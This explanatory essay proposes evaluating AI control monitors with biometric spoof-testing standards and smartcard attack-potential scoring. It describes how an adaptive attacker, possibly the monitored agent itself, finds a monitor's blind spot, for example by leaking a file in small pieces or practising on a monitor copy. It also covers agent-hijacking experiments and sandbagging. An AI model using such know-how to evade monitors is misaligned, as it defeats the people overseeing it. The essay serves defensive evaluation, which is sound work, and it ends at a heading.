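# Evaluating AI Control Against Adaptive Red Teams with Biometric Testing Methods

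## What is being tested, and why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

AI control means deploying an AI system under measures meant to keep it from causing serious harm even if it tries to. The operator does not need to settle whether the system has good intentions. The operator might run an AI agent (a model that acts on its own, such as by editing files or sending email) in an isolated part of a network, require human approval for certain steps, and set up a monitor. A monitor is a model, program or person that reviews the agent's actions and flags suspicious ones for someone to block or investigate.

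Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that nearly all of the most advanced AI systems use monitoring and intervention tools, though with varying rigour. Operators can monitor a system's inputs, outputs, internal computations or chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers are studying how humans and weaker, more trusted models could oversee a stronger, untrusted model that might work against its operators. Casper and Mindermann also call monitors "imperfect and vulnerable to adversarial attacks". Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, largely agree, writing that monitoring can prevent many unintentional harms but is least dependable against attacks optimised to defeat it.

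"Control" also has a looser sense, which covers any ability to steer or halt a system. In the narrow sense, the system itself may be the opponent, which makes testing difficult. Testers have to stage attacks, because an operator can't just run the monitor for a year and count its failures. Serious attempts at harm should be rare, and the alarm log doesn't show the ones the monitor missed. Laboratories that test fingerprint and face scanners have staged attacks for more than twenty years for a similar reason.

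### Recognition and spoof detection

A biometric system recognises people by bodily features such as fingerprints, faces or irises. It stores a reference sample when a person enrols. Later it compares a new sample from the sensor with that reference and accepts the person if the two are similar enough. According to the international security standard ISO/IEC 19989-3 (2020), this usually stops an impostor who presents their own finger, because people's natural features differ and the comparison detects the difference.

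Comparing a sample with the enrolled finger does little to stop a good copy, because the copy is made to resemble that finger. In *Presentation Attack Detection*, Busch (2024), who leads the ISO working group on the subject, shows how attackers made such a copy in 1999. They lifted a print from a smooth surface such as glass with iron powder and tape, scanned it, closed the gaps in the ridge lines, inverted the image, printed it on a transparent slide and used the slide to etch a circuit board. An example from 2018 is a custom silicone face mask that cost more than $3,000.

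The general term for such tricks is a presentation attack. The testing standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023) defines it as a presentation to the sensor "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". This includes attempts to avoid recognition, say by a watchlist camera, as well as attempts to pass as someone else. Spoof detection is the added component that classifies a presentation as normal or an attack.

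Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* counts a fake as a valid test of spoof detection only if it would pass verification with spoof detection absent or switched off. A fake that the comparison would reject anyway does not test spoof detection. How much spoof detection matters depends on the system, but *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) reports that without it, most state-of-the-art face systems fall to simple attacks that an ordinary person would spot easily.

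AI agents create a similar gap in ordinary computer security. An agent usually holds valid credentials and would send any harmful command through the same channel as its useful ones. A permission check will pass both if the agent has the right to issue them, so the monitor has to judge what each command is for.

### Two errors and one threshold

Spoof detectors and AI monitors both sort cases into hostile and normal, so both can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of attacks of a given type that the detector passes as normal. The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags as attacks. The ISO standard defines both formally. In biometrics, a false alarm inconveniences a legitimate user, and a miss may let an intruder in. With an AI agent, a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time or stalls useful work, and a miss may let a harmful action through.

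Most automated detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose a monitor scores each action from 0 to 100 for suspicion, and the agent takes 10,000 normal actions a day. With invented but not outlandish numbers, the operator's options might look like this:

| Alarm threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per day |
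|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 50 | 10% | 1% | 100 |
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 1,000 |

An operator whose staff can investigate a hundred alarms a day must accept a miss rate of 10% or pay for a better monitor. A miss rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the false alarm rate, since a monitor that flags every action misses no attacks.

The trade-off exists because some normal cases look like attacks. Busch gives the example of makeup, which an impostor can use to resemble someone else but which plenty of honest users also wear. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes a similar problem in AI. The institute tested monitors designed to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The monitors were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. The institute suggests that monitors sometimes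 cannot tell sandbagging from honest mistakes, which models make more often when the work is hard, and that this leads to more false alarms.

Summary scores such as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal case, can hide all this. For example, a detector might give every attack a score of 50, 99% of normal cases a score near zero, and the remaining 1% scores above 90. Its AUROC is 0.99, which looks excellent. But if the operator can tolerate a false alarm rate of only 0.5%, the threshold must be above 90, and the detector catches no attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), concludes that AUROC does not indicate protection at the low false alarm rates that deployed systems need.

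### What an attacker does with the last one per cent

The attacks discussed so far have been fixed. In practice, the defender builds a detector, and the attacker then chooses what to send against it.

In another invented case, a red team (the testers who play the attacker) assembles 1,000 attacks on a monitor, with ten examples of each of 100 attack types. Attacks of the same type use the same method. The monitor catches every example of 99 types. It misses all ten of the last type, in which the agent copies out a secret file in hundreds of pieces, each too small to look odd. Because the monitor caught 990 of the 1,000 attacks, its developer reports a detection rate of 99%.

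If a defense stops 99 of the 100 attack types on a list, an attacker who picks from the list at random would get through once in a hundred tries, but one who knows which type still works will use only that type and get through every time.

An attacker could search for the type of attack the monitor misses by trying the types one by one against the live monitor. This would take about fifty attempts on average, and all but the last would raise an alarm, so an operator who shut the agent down at the first alarm would probably stop the search. But the attacker might also search without raising alarms, by practising on a copy of the monitor, reading a published description of it, or working out what a reviewer of single actions is bound to overlook.

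Another monitor could have the same headline figure of 99% but spread its misses evenly, letting through 1% of every attack type, so that an attacker has no weak type to find. If nothing happens after a failed attempt, the attacker can still gain by repetition. With 25 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, which is bad but far from certain success on the first try.

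ISO/IEC use a similar comparison in the introduction to the 2023 standard. One spoof detector catches 90% of attacks overall but misses every attack of one of the ten attack types. Another catches 85% of attacks of every type. In a security analysis, the first detector is worse despite its higher average, because anyone who learns which type it misses can defeat it every time. It is better only if something prevents attackers from using that type.

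In the invented case, the red team's list happened to include the attack type that defeated the system. ISO/IEC give reasons to think a real list is less likely to do so. Almost any material that can hold a ridge pattern might make a fake finger, and its age, thickness, moisture, temperature and mixture all affect the detector. Tens of thousands of types can easily be defined from current materials alone. A proper statistical analysis would need hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its error rates still would not apply to new materials. The things an AI agent can write or do are, if anything, harder to list.

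### Fixed tests and adaptive ones

A static benchmark is a fixed set of attacks chosen before the defence under test was known. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack in response. The two can produce very different results, as an experiment in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* showed in January 2025. The experiment, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards institute NIST, studied agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in an email, file or web page that an agent will read, and the agent follows them.

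CAISI staff tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public test framework with four simulated settings. That version resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the tasks in one setting and tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although nobody had tuned them for those settings.

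The model is two years old, so the 81% does not predict how today's agents would perform. The experiment isolates the effect of the attacker, because the model stayed the same while the measured risk went from modest to severe.

CAISI also found that the average success rate across five hijacking tasks rose from 57% to 80% when testers tried each attack 25 times instead of once. Repeated attempts help because a language model may respond differently to the same input. A benchmark that allows one attempt per attack understates the risk wherever a real attacker can keep trying.

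More recent models can also be hijacked with enough attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 hijacking attempts against 13 leading models. Participants succeeded at least once against every model, but the number of successes differed sharply between models. One success in so many attempts is a minor failure, so these differences are probably more useful to a buyer than the fact that every model failed.

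In all of these tests, the attacker is an outsider trying to take over an agent. In AI control, the opponent is the agent itself, and these tests don't show whether a model would search for weaknesses as well as a team of human specialists. Either way, a fixed set of attacks shows only the minimum an attacker can achieve. It can reveal weaknesses in a monitor, but a monitor that passes may still have weaknesses that nobody looked for. Public attack sets also become less informative over time. Bengio and colleagues describe a "cat and mouse" game in which developers train their models against newly discovered attacks and attackers look for others, so success against last year's attacks may show mainly that the developer has studied them.

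Static benchmarks are still useful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) argues for a complete, reproducible procedure because without one, it is hard to separate real differences in robustness from differences in how the evaluators ran the test. Adaptive tests are open to this objection, since a weak red team makes any monitor look good. Biometric tests have the same problem. ISO/IEC acknowledge that a different tester may achieve a higher or lower error rate with the same type of fake, and that another laboratory may not be able to reproduce a result. A fixed set of attacks is therefore a reasonable way to compare two monitors, or to check that an update has not reintroduced an old vulnerability, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a monitor will hold against someone who is trying to beat it.

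Biometrics is an attractive model because its testers have had to turn inventive attacks into results that a buyer or regulator can use. For example, they report errors separately for each attack type and rate the effort an attack requires. But following the ISO standards does not by itself make a test adaptive. In 2021 BixeLab, a biometrics testing laboratory, held a workshop that presented red teaming as an alternative to testing based on those standards, according to Biometric Update's *'Red Teaming' approach to biometric spoof attack detection testing discussed by BixeLab*.

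A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published scheme that applies biometric spoof-testing standards to AI control, though one may exist in a forum post or a draft certification document. The nearest parallel is *Beyond AUROC*, which recommends judging jailbreak detectors by their detection rate for each family of attacks under a strict limit on false alarms. This is close to biometric practice on error rates, but jailbreak detection is a narrower problem than control. Applying biometric methods to AI control is therefore a proposal built from documented parts and is not yet an established method.

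## The ISO standard for spoof detection: one error rate for each attack type

The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires testers of spoof detectors to report a separate error rate for each attack type. ISO (2023) published the current edition with IEC, which sets electrical standards. The standard prescribes how to measure and report errors, but certification schemes and buyers set the pass mark. It covers only attacks at the sensor, and a different standard covers attacks that replace the data behind the sensor. Czechia adopted the standard in 2024, and the entry in a Czech database of product standards, *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, 2024), has the text in English.

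### Why ordinary biometric testing does not carry over

An ordinary biometric test measures how often a system mistakes one person for another or fails to recognise an enrolled user. Testers recruit volunteers who resemble the people who will use the system. Once they have enough volunteers, adding more or using a different group should barely change the error rates. ISO/IEC list five ways spoof testing differs from this.

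One is that testers cannot assemble a representative sample of attacks, as the example of fake fingers showed. A bigger test averages out random variation among fakes made to one recipe, but not the differences between recipes, which are systematic. The number of presentations needed grows in proportion to the number of recipes.

Products are also harder to compare. Testers can rank two face recognition systems by running both on the same images, but which of two spoof detectors is better may depend on where the buyer plans to install it. Attackers also behave differently from the volunteers in an ordinary test, who try to use the system properly and fail only from inexperience. Attackers look for any weakness, and their success rate can depend heavily on what they know.

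Automated testing is often not an option. Spoof detectors tend to have extra sensors, so images collected with one device may be no use for testing another, and even a slight change in hardware or software can invalidate earlier measurements. This problem is probably smaller for AI monitors that read text, since a tester can store a transcript exactly and replay it to a new monitor, although the stored transcript can't change in response to that monitor.

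The last difference concerns quality. Poor images usually raise the error rate of a recognition system, but a fake finger can give a better image than a real one. ISO/IEC therefore think it reasonable, at least in a security evaluation, to assume that the attacker always achieves the best possible quality. This assumption gives a minimum detection rate for the attacks tested, and it saves time because testers need not try clumsy versions. They then separately rate the effort and expertise needed to achieve that quality.

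### Misses, false alarms and non-responses

The standard's term for an attack type is "presentation attack instrument species", meaning a class of fakes that are made the same way but copy different people. For example, silicone fingers cast from the same mixture in the same kind of mould are one type, regardless of whose fingerprints they copy.

The miss rate, APCER (attack presentation classification error rate), applies to one such type:

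APCER = 1 − (attacks of this type that the detector flags) / (all attacks of this type)

If a tester presents 100 gelatine fingers and the detector flags 93, the APCER for gelatine is 7%. The test report must also give the underlying counts, in total and for each type, and break them down by the person whose features each fake imitates.

The false alarm rate, BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate), has a similar formula:

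BPCER = (normal presentations that the detector flags) / (all normal presentations)

This rate depends heavily on what counts as normal use. The vendor of a fingerprint sensor might define it as pressing a clean finger on the glass, but a test that excluded people with dirty fingers would make the sensor look better than it would be in ordinary use. ISO/IEC warn that false alarms may be most frequent among users who only just follow the vendor's instructions, and they require evaluators to define normal use for the intended population and justify the definition. Similarly, if testers measure an AI agent monitor's false alarms only on tidy, successful runs, they will miss the ones it raises over abandoned scripts and repeated failed logins.

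Sometimes a detector returns no result, for example because a fake looks so unrealistic that the sensor does not register it. Evaluators report the share of presentations that get no response as two further rates, the attack presentation non-response rate (APNRR) for each attack type and the bona fide presentation non-response rate (BPNRR). They have to define a non-response, for example as no image within five seconds, and specify when it counts towards the error rates. A high APNRR can benefit the designer, since any response might give the attacker a clue about how the detector works. For an AI monitor, the equivalent might be a timeout on a very long transcript. Whether the timeout is harmless depends on whether the agent's action goes ahead anyway.

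### Ten attack types and two systems

In the standard's example of two detectors, testers present each of ten attack types 100 times. System 1 detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth. System 2 detects 85 of the 100 attacks of each type.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed, out of 1,000 | 100 | 150 |
| Mean miss rate | 10% | 15% |
| Miss rate for the worst type | 100% | 15% |
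| Mean miss rate without the tenth type | 0% | 15% |

Which system is better depends on how often attackers use the tenth type. System 1 misses every attack of that type and no others, while System 2 misses 15% of attacks of each type. System 1 is therefore better if the tenth type makes up less than 15% of attacks. Attackers who pick among the ten types at random use it 10% of the time, so System 1 is slightly better against them. An attacker who knows about the weakness would use the tenth type every time, and System 1 would miss every attack.

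A buyer can sometimes keep *p* low. If the tenth attack type is a full silicone mask and a guard stands next to the camera, few attackers will try it, and System 1 stops every other type in the test. System 2 is the safer choice at an unattended door.

An attacker who knows nothing about either system needs a similar number of attempts to get past each one. Trying the ten types in random order, this attacker needs 5.5 attempts on average to get past System 1. Getting past System 2 takes 6.7 attempts on average, if each attempt has an independent 15% chance of success. After the first success, an attacker can get past System 1 every time and tell others how, while System 2 still stops 85% of attempts.

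### The worst attack within the attacker's means

Attackers also differ in capability, which ISO/IEC measure as attack potential, taking into account an attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. Evaluators rate each attack on a scale of minimal, basic, enhanced-basic, moderate, high and beyond high, using a points scheme from the related ISO/IEC 19989 series. A revision of that series' part on spoof detection began in March 2026, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 19989-3*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute.

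The miss rate at a given attack potential, written APCER with the subscript AP, is the APCER of the most successful attack type rated at or below that potential:

APCER(AP) = the largest APCER among all tested types with attack potential AP or lower

Suppose evaluators rate the tenth attack type in the example as high potential and the other nine as moderate or lower. System 1 then has an APCER of 0% at moderate potential and 100% at high potential, while System 2 has 15% at both. A shop worried about opportunists might reasonably buy System 1, but an embassy might not.

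ISO/IEC use the maximum because an attacker can be expected to choose whichever method works best within their means. Attackers who know less than the laboratory and pick a method at random, or because it is easy to make, would succeed less often than this figure suggests. An average also depends on which attack types the laboratory tests, and adding types can lower it but can never lower the maximum. If the laboratory adds ten more attack types and System 1 detects them all, its mean miss rate halves from 10% to 5%, although anyone with the right mask can still get past it.

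ISO/IEC also make a weaker argument, that the highest observed rate is a more reliable security metric because attackers may use types that nobody tested. The highest rate is more cautious than the mean, but an untested type can still succeed more often than any tested type. Elsewhere in the standard, ISO/IEC warn that the results give no information about untested attacks.

The maximum error rate is the same for a detector that is weak against one attack type and a detector that is equally weak against ten. It also tends to be too high when testers make only a few presentations of each type, because it is the highest of many rough estimates. This is one reason why certification schemes fix sample sizes. A test report must include the error rate for each type, but the maximum is optional.

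### Searching for an attack that works

According to ISO/IEC, a miss rate above zero proves only that the attack can succeed. If 3 of 100 gelatine fingers get through, that does not show the system is 97% secure against gelatine. A tester who spent another week learning how moist to keep the gelatine and how hard to press might get 30% through, and a different laboratory might get another rate.

The standard therefore describes a two-phase search for effective attacks. The evaluator first tries many fakes, then tests each one that got through many more times and measures its miss rate. If the rate exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, the attack counts as successful. Under the strictest version, the threshold is 0%, so a fake succeeds if it gets through once in each phase. Even when a fake stays below the threshold, the evaluator should try to improve how they make or present it.

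Measuring the rate again with new data also corrects for luck. Some fakes succeed in the first phase by chance, so their first-phase results would exaggerate how dangerous they are.

This search is the part of the standard that most resembles an adaptive red team, but a laboratory can skip it. The conformance clause lists the requirements for an evaluation and does not include the clause on iterative testing. That clause is also worded permissively, using "can" and "should". A laboratory can therefore test with a fixed set of fakes, report every rate correctly and still conform.

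The standard is stricter about disclosure. Because the tester's skill affects the result so much, reports must describe the experience of the people who made and presented the fakes, and how much the evaluator knew about the detector. In tests of identity verification, they must also state what happens after a failed attempt, including any feedback such as "finger too wet". An attacker can learn from such feedback, much as an AI agent could learn from a monitor that explains why it blocked a command.

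Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of IT products, requires evaluators to search for attacks that defeat the product. ISO/IEC describe two stages for spoof detectors. In functional testing, evaluators check the error rates and may use a standardised toolbox of fakes. If the product passes, they try to defeat it, and may build a fake that gets through reproducibly, which the standard calls a "golden fake". As a basic rule, the product fails if one repeatable attack within the attack potential under test succeeds, however good its error rates were.

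### Testing the detector and testing the full system

When evaluators test a spoof detector by itself, they see its verdict or score for each presentation. Some products don't show this output. An iris camera may fail to capture a fake eye, and evaluators cannot tell whether the spoof detector or an image-quality check was responsible. For such products, they count how often the device captures a usable sample from each type of fake.

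A full-system test adds the comparison with the enrolled person. An impostor's fake now has to look natural to the spoof detector, pass the quality checks and match the target. The share of an attack type that does all this is IAPAR, the impostor attack presentation accept rate:

IAPAR = (impostor attacks of this type that the system accepts) / (all impostor attacks of this type)

In an invented example, testers present 100 masks. The spoof detector passes 40 of them, the quality check rejects 10 of those and the comparison rejects another 25. The detector's APCER is 40% and the system's IAPAR is 5%. The buyer mainly wants to know the IAPAR, since it measures how often the system accepts a mask. But the high APCER means that the system relies heavily on the comparison to stop masks, so masks with a better likeness could be accepted far more often.

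Success also depends on what the attacker wants. Someone forced to unlock a phone may want it to reject them, so ISO/IEC define a separate rejection rate for people who hide their identity.

A low IAPAR can come from a system that is merely strict. The operator can always reduce it by demanding a closer match, at the price of turning away genuine users, and a system that rejects everyone has an IAPAR of zero. The 2023 edition introduced a measure that exposes this, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR). It adds the false reject rate (FRR), the share of genuine users whom the system rejects, at the same threshold:

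RIAPAR = IAPAR + FRR

A system that rejects everyone has a RIAPAR of 100% (an IAPAR of 0% plus an FRR of 100%), and so does a system that accepts everyone. In the standard's illustration, a strict threshold gives an IAPAR of 0% and an FRR of 65%, for a RIAPAR of 65%. A looser threshold accepts 41% of attacks but rejects only 1% of genuine users, for a RIAPAR of 42%. In a second illustration, a well-chosen threshold gives rates of 3% and 4%, for a RIAPAR of 7%.

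Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch (2020), in *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations*, tested a commercial face recognition system with 428 attempts by people who had made themselves up to look like someone else. They set the threshold at four levels of strictness, defined by how often the system would mistake one ordinary person for another. They use older names for the component rates.

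| Ordinary impostors accepted | Makeup attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected | RIAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.01% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 6.3% | 0.03% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 17.1% | 0.03% | 17.1% |

The strictest setting admitted no makeup attacks, but RIAPAR also counts rejected genuine users. It favours the second setting, which admitted 9 of the 428 attacks and rejected almost no genuine users. The first and third settings have nearly the same RIAPAR, although one rejects about one genuine user in sixteen and admits no attacks, while the other admits about one attack in sixteen and rarely rejects a genuine user. The operators of a bank vault and a gym would choose differently between these two settings, but RIAPAR doesn't help them choose because it gives both types of error equal weight.

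ISO/IEC require this sum for full systems but forbid combining APCER and BPCER for detectors, which is a little odd. The best defence is that evaluators must also report IAPAR and FRR separately, so the sum serves as a check on those rates and cannot replace them.

### What ACER leaves out

Academic papers often replace the separate rates with the average classification error rate:

ACER = (APCER + BPCER) / 2

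Some papers call the same formula the half-total error rate. ISO/IEC describe reporting such an aggregate as "not conformant". Busch advises against both the half-total error rate and the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate.

ACER loses information in two ways. It averages misses with false alarms, so a detector that misses 20% of attacks and raises no false alarms gets the same 10% as one that catches every attack and flags 20% of honest users. Many papers also calculate APCER over all attacks together, which hides the differences between types. If neither system in the ten-type example raises false alarms, System 1 has an ACER of 5% and System 2 has one of 7.5%, so System 1 scores better despite its fatal weakness.

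Something close to this happened in an experiment on disguises such as wigs and makeup. Heusch, George and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks*, compared a detector that uses colour images with one that uses shortwave infrared. Their ACERs were 10.5% and 11.5%, which suggests two similar and fairly good detectors. The miss rates for each type of disguise look very different:

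| Disguise | Colour detector | Infrared detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wig | 95% | 95% |
| Tattoo | 0% | 96% |
| Glasses | 69% | 1% |
| Makeup | 8% | 14% |

Each detector missed at least one type of disguise about 95% of the time. The averages hid this partly because 258 of the 344 disguises in the test set were makeup, which both detectors handled fairly well. The false alarm rate was also close to zero, so averaging it with the miss rate roughly halved the figure. The breakdown is far more useful to a developer because it shows that combining the detectors might deal with glasses and tattoos, where each is strong where the other is weak, but that neither detects wigs reliably. To their credit, Heusch and colleagues published the breakdown for disguises and stated that they departed from the standard's rule on separate attack types to measure robustness across a wide range of attacks.

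The miss rates of a more recent iris detector also differ widely between attack types. *Diff-IrisPAD* (Sharma, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall ACER of 30.5%. The detector missed fewer than 1% of attacks in the "artefacts" category but 82% of contact lenses and 83% of synthetic irises, so an attacker who can buy patterned contact lenses would beat it about four times out of five. Its developers trained it without any attack images, which is a hard problem, and it did much better than the earlier methods they compared it with.

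Sharma and colleagues note that ACER is deprecated but still common because it allows comparison with earlier work. Other papers present it as part of the standard. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Lorenz, George and Marcel, 2026) compares 24 image models by ACER "following ISO/IEC 30107-3" and breaks down its main results by dataset instead of attack type. *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) reports ACER "in accordance with" the standard, and *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) lists it among the standard's metrics. A reader who trusted these descriptions could easily conclude that the results show security against a deliberate attacker.

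Researchers can reasonably use an average when they only want to know which of two dozen models learns the most from the same data. Also, not every ACER pools the attack types. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) defines APCER as the maximum across attack types, then averages it with BPCER. Under that definition, System 1's ACER would rise from 5% to 50%.

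Researchers who want a single number can still conform to the standard by fixing the miss rate of the worst attack type within a given attack potential and reporting the resulting false alarm rate. BPCER20, for instance, is the false alarm rate when that miss rate is 5%, or one in twenty. System 1 would do badly on this measure because its operator would have to tighten the threshold until the detector caught 95% of the tenth attack type, which might flag a large share of genuine users. Fixing the false alarm rate instead does not rule out averaging over attack types. *VISER* (2026), a paper on iris detectors, measures APCER at a false alarm rate of 1%, which keeps the two kinds of error separate, but it averages over all attack types to produce its final ranking.

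## Smartcard certification: how attacker effort is turned into a score

Attack potential is a central idea in Common Criteria, and smartcard laboratories apply it in unusual detail. A smartcard is the small computer inside a bank card, passport or SIM card. It holds secret keys, and an attacker who buys or steals one can take it apart in private. An attacker with enough time and money will probably extract the keys, so evaluators try to state how much effort the card can withstand.

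In a Common Criteria evaluation, the developer submits a product and a document stating its security claims. An independent laboratory studies the design and attacks the product. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue a certificate. The EU's version has two broad levels of assurance. According to ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, "substantial" assurance concerns attackers with "limited skills and resources", and "high" assurance concerns those with "significant skills and resources". These phrases are too vague to settle disagreements about a particular attack, so evaluators use points to score the effort it requires.

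*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the rules for awarding points. ENISA expects a laboratory to spend about three person-months testing a new chip at the most demanding level. It provides a catalogue of attack methods, such as disturbing a chip with light so that it skips an instruction, or working out a key from the chip's power consumption. Laboratories must consider every method but need not try them all, and ENISA encourages them to look for new ones.

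The document's legal notice is out of date because it still describes the document as a draft that is not yet binding. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created the EU scheme, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added version 2 of the smartcard document to the scheme's list of applicable documents. The amendment took effect on 29 December 2025, remains in force, and covers certifications that began on or after that date. Those already under way could continue with the earlier version. National authorities had endorsed version 2 in March 2025, so the legal step took about nine months. Eurosmart, an industry association, calls the process for updating the list cumbersome.

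### Points for two phases

Evaluators divide an attack into two phases. Discovery, which ENISA calls identification, is the work of creating the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is repeating it on another copy of the product. ENISA separates the two phases, unlike the general Common Criteria method, because people who rely on a certificate need to know how much effort an attack takes both to demonstrate and to carry out once someone has published a script.

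For each phase, evaluators award points for the time the attack takes:

| Time needed | Discovery | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |
| More than four months (exceptional) | 6 | 10 |

The same amount of time usually earns more points in exploitation than in discovery. ENISA does not explain why, but a plausible reason is that an attacker spends the discovery time once and the exploitation time on every card.

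An attack scores no points for expertise if a layman can carry it out, and up to 7 points in discovery if it takes a team of experts from different fields. A "proficient" attacker can follow a published procedure and adjust the settings, while an "expert" can invent an attack or adapt one to a new target. Laboratories must rate how difficult the attack would be for outsiders, so the score doesn't drop if their own staff find it easy because they carried out a similar one last year.

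Knowledge of the product earns nothing if the information is public and up to 9 points if only a few people at the developer have it. Access is scored by how many cards the attacker needs, which may be more than one if, for example, the attack often destroys them. Fewer than ten cards earn no points, and more than a hundred earn 3 in discovery and 6 in exploitation. Equipment is rated mainly by price. Tools that cost up to €10,000 are "standard", those between €10,000 and €200,000 are "specialised", and those above €200,000 are "bespoke".

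The last factor covers open samples and samples whose secret keys the evaluators know. Open samples are test cards that let evaluators run their own software or bypass some protections. Relying on either kind of sample can add as many as 9 points in discovery. ENISA forbids using them in exploitation, when the attacker has only ordinary cards.

Suppose a laboratory finds that a laser pulse at the right moment makes a card skip its PIN check. With invented details, the evaluators might score the attack like this:

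| Factor | Discovery | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | 3 | Half a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge | Under a confidentiality agreement | 2 | Only the script | 0 |
| Access | 20 cards | 1 | One card | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Open samples | None | 0 | Not allowed | – |
| Total | | 14 | | 9 |

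The two totals add up to 23. A score of 16 to 20 means the card resists attackers with basic attack potential, 21 to 24 enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 moderate, and 31 or more high. Scores below 16 earn no rating. This card therefore resists enhanced-basic attackers and would fail if its developer had claimed moderate or high resistance. The easiest successful attack sets the rating, even if the card withstood many harder ones.

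The bands apply only to smartcards and similar devices. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives the bands for the general method, in which an attack scoring 25 points or more is rated "beyond high". The smartcard threshold for that rating is 31, but the two scores are not comparable because the general method awards points only once for the whole attack.

### The script assumption

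ENISA assumes that whoever discovers an attack writes step-by-step instructions and that a different attacker then follows them. In the laser example, the instructions give the exact spot on the chip and the moment to fire. The second attacker doesn't have to search for either, so the attack takes half a day instead of three weeks and requires a proficient attacker rather than an expert.

This is a worst case, as ENISA acknowledges. Criminals who attack cards for profit may not want to share their methods with rival gangs. But a certificate has to hold for years, and the developer can't control what attackers publish. The assumption seems at least as reasonable for attacks on AI monitors, since copying a text that worked takes almost no effort.

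Sometimes the discovery phase completes the attack, so the exploitation phase adds no points. For example, if every card holds the same master key and the first attacker extracts it, the script includes that key.

Adding the scores for the two phases hides some of the information gained by separating them. Suppose one attack scores 20 for discovery and 4 for exploitation, and another scores 10 and 14. Both total 24 and get the same rating. Until someone publishes a script, the second attack is more likely because it is easier to discover. After that, the first is much worse because almost anyone can repeat it. A buyer worried about published attacks should look at the exploitation points as well as the total.

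Scores can also fall as attack methods become familiar. When a laboratory develops a new kind of attack, the time and expertise that went into it count towards the score only until a date set by the certification body. After that, evaluators treat the method as known. Under the Commission's 2025 amendment, a certification body may reassess an unchanged product in light of new threats, and it should withdraw the certificate if the product fails.

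### Estimating an attack that nobody has finished

The time in the score is an estimate of how long a real attacker would need, not the number of hours the laboratory spent. ENISA notes that evaluators are unlikely to attack a product for more than three months, so a score based on laboratory hours could not reflect attacks that take longer than that. Evaluators often stop once they have shown that an attack would work, and in many cases they estimate the exploitation phase without carrying it out.

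An attack can look easier than it is if the evaluators stop early. If an experiment reveals a few bytes of a key, they have to consider how an attacker would get the rest. The attacker might measure more bytes the same way, or the remainder might be short enough to try every possibility. The laboratory can skip some of the remaining experiments only if it has clearly gained access to something the card protects and the complete attack is realistic.

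To extrapolate to the row for more than four months, evaluators must have measurements or an analysis that shows how the attack time scales. For example, they might measure how many power readings they need to recover a key with some protections disabled, then calculate how many they would need with all of them enabled. ENISA does not accept intuition or lucky successes as grounds for extrapolating.

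The developer sees the points and the reasons for them before certification and can challenge either. If the developer disputes a well-founded extrapolation, the laboratory has to do more testing and inform the certification body. This extra work does not count towards the planned workload, so a developer cannot use a dispute to reduce the testing of other attacks. The developer, laboratory and certification body then discuss the score, and the certification body decides if they cannot agree.

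A card may disable itself when it detects an attack, so searching ordinary cards for a weak spot could destroy hundreds of them. Evaluators can instead scan for weak spots safely on an open sample and then attack the real card. When they do this, they calculate one score for an attacker who has no open samples and another for the work they actually did, including the points for the samples. The lower score normally counts. ENISA expects the two scores to be close and requires further analysis if they are not.

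Evaluators also have to consider "sibling products", which are cards already on sale that resemble the target but have fewer protections. If an attacker could practise on one of these, the open sample earns fewer points. An older or weaker version of an AI monitor could serve the same purpose if it was easy to obtain.

### When an attack is "not practical"

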